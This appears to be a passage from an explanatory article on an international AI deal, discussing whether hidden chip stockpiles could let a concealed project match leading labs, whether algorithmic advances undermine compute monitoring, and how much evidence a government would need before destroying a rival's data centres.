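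Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Researchers also use a great deal of computing capacity on experiments, beyond any single training run. The disclosure makes it much more plausible that a hidden project could reproduce many of the models the leading companies released in 2026, provided it knew how, but for these reasons it does not show that such a project could keep up with those companies.

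The plan would give a hidden project technical knowledge, because it requires companies to publish their AI research. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Hiding 1% of the world's chips would then be more than enough. The plan tries to restrict dangerous research and to get most of its progress from adding monitored chips, which a hidden project could not copy. Defenders also argue that most improvements in algorithms depend on large-scale computing. If they are wrong, the number of hidden chips would be a poor measure of the danger.

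A third objection is that the evidence may be too weak for a government to act on. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous. They could also argue about whether a hidden project existed. A government that started from a 10% prior and would act only if it was 95% sure would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. With the ratios used earlier, heat, purchases and a genuinely independent insider reach only 60, which raises the probability to 87%. A government that acted at that point would be wrong about one time in eight.
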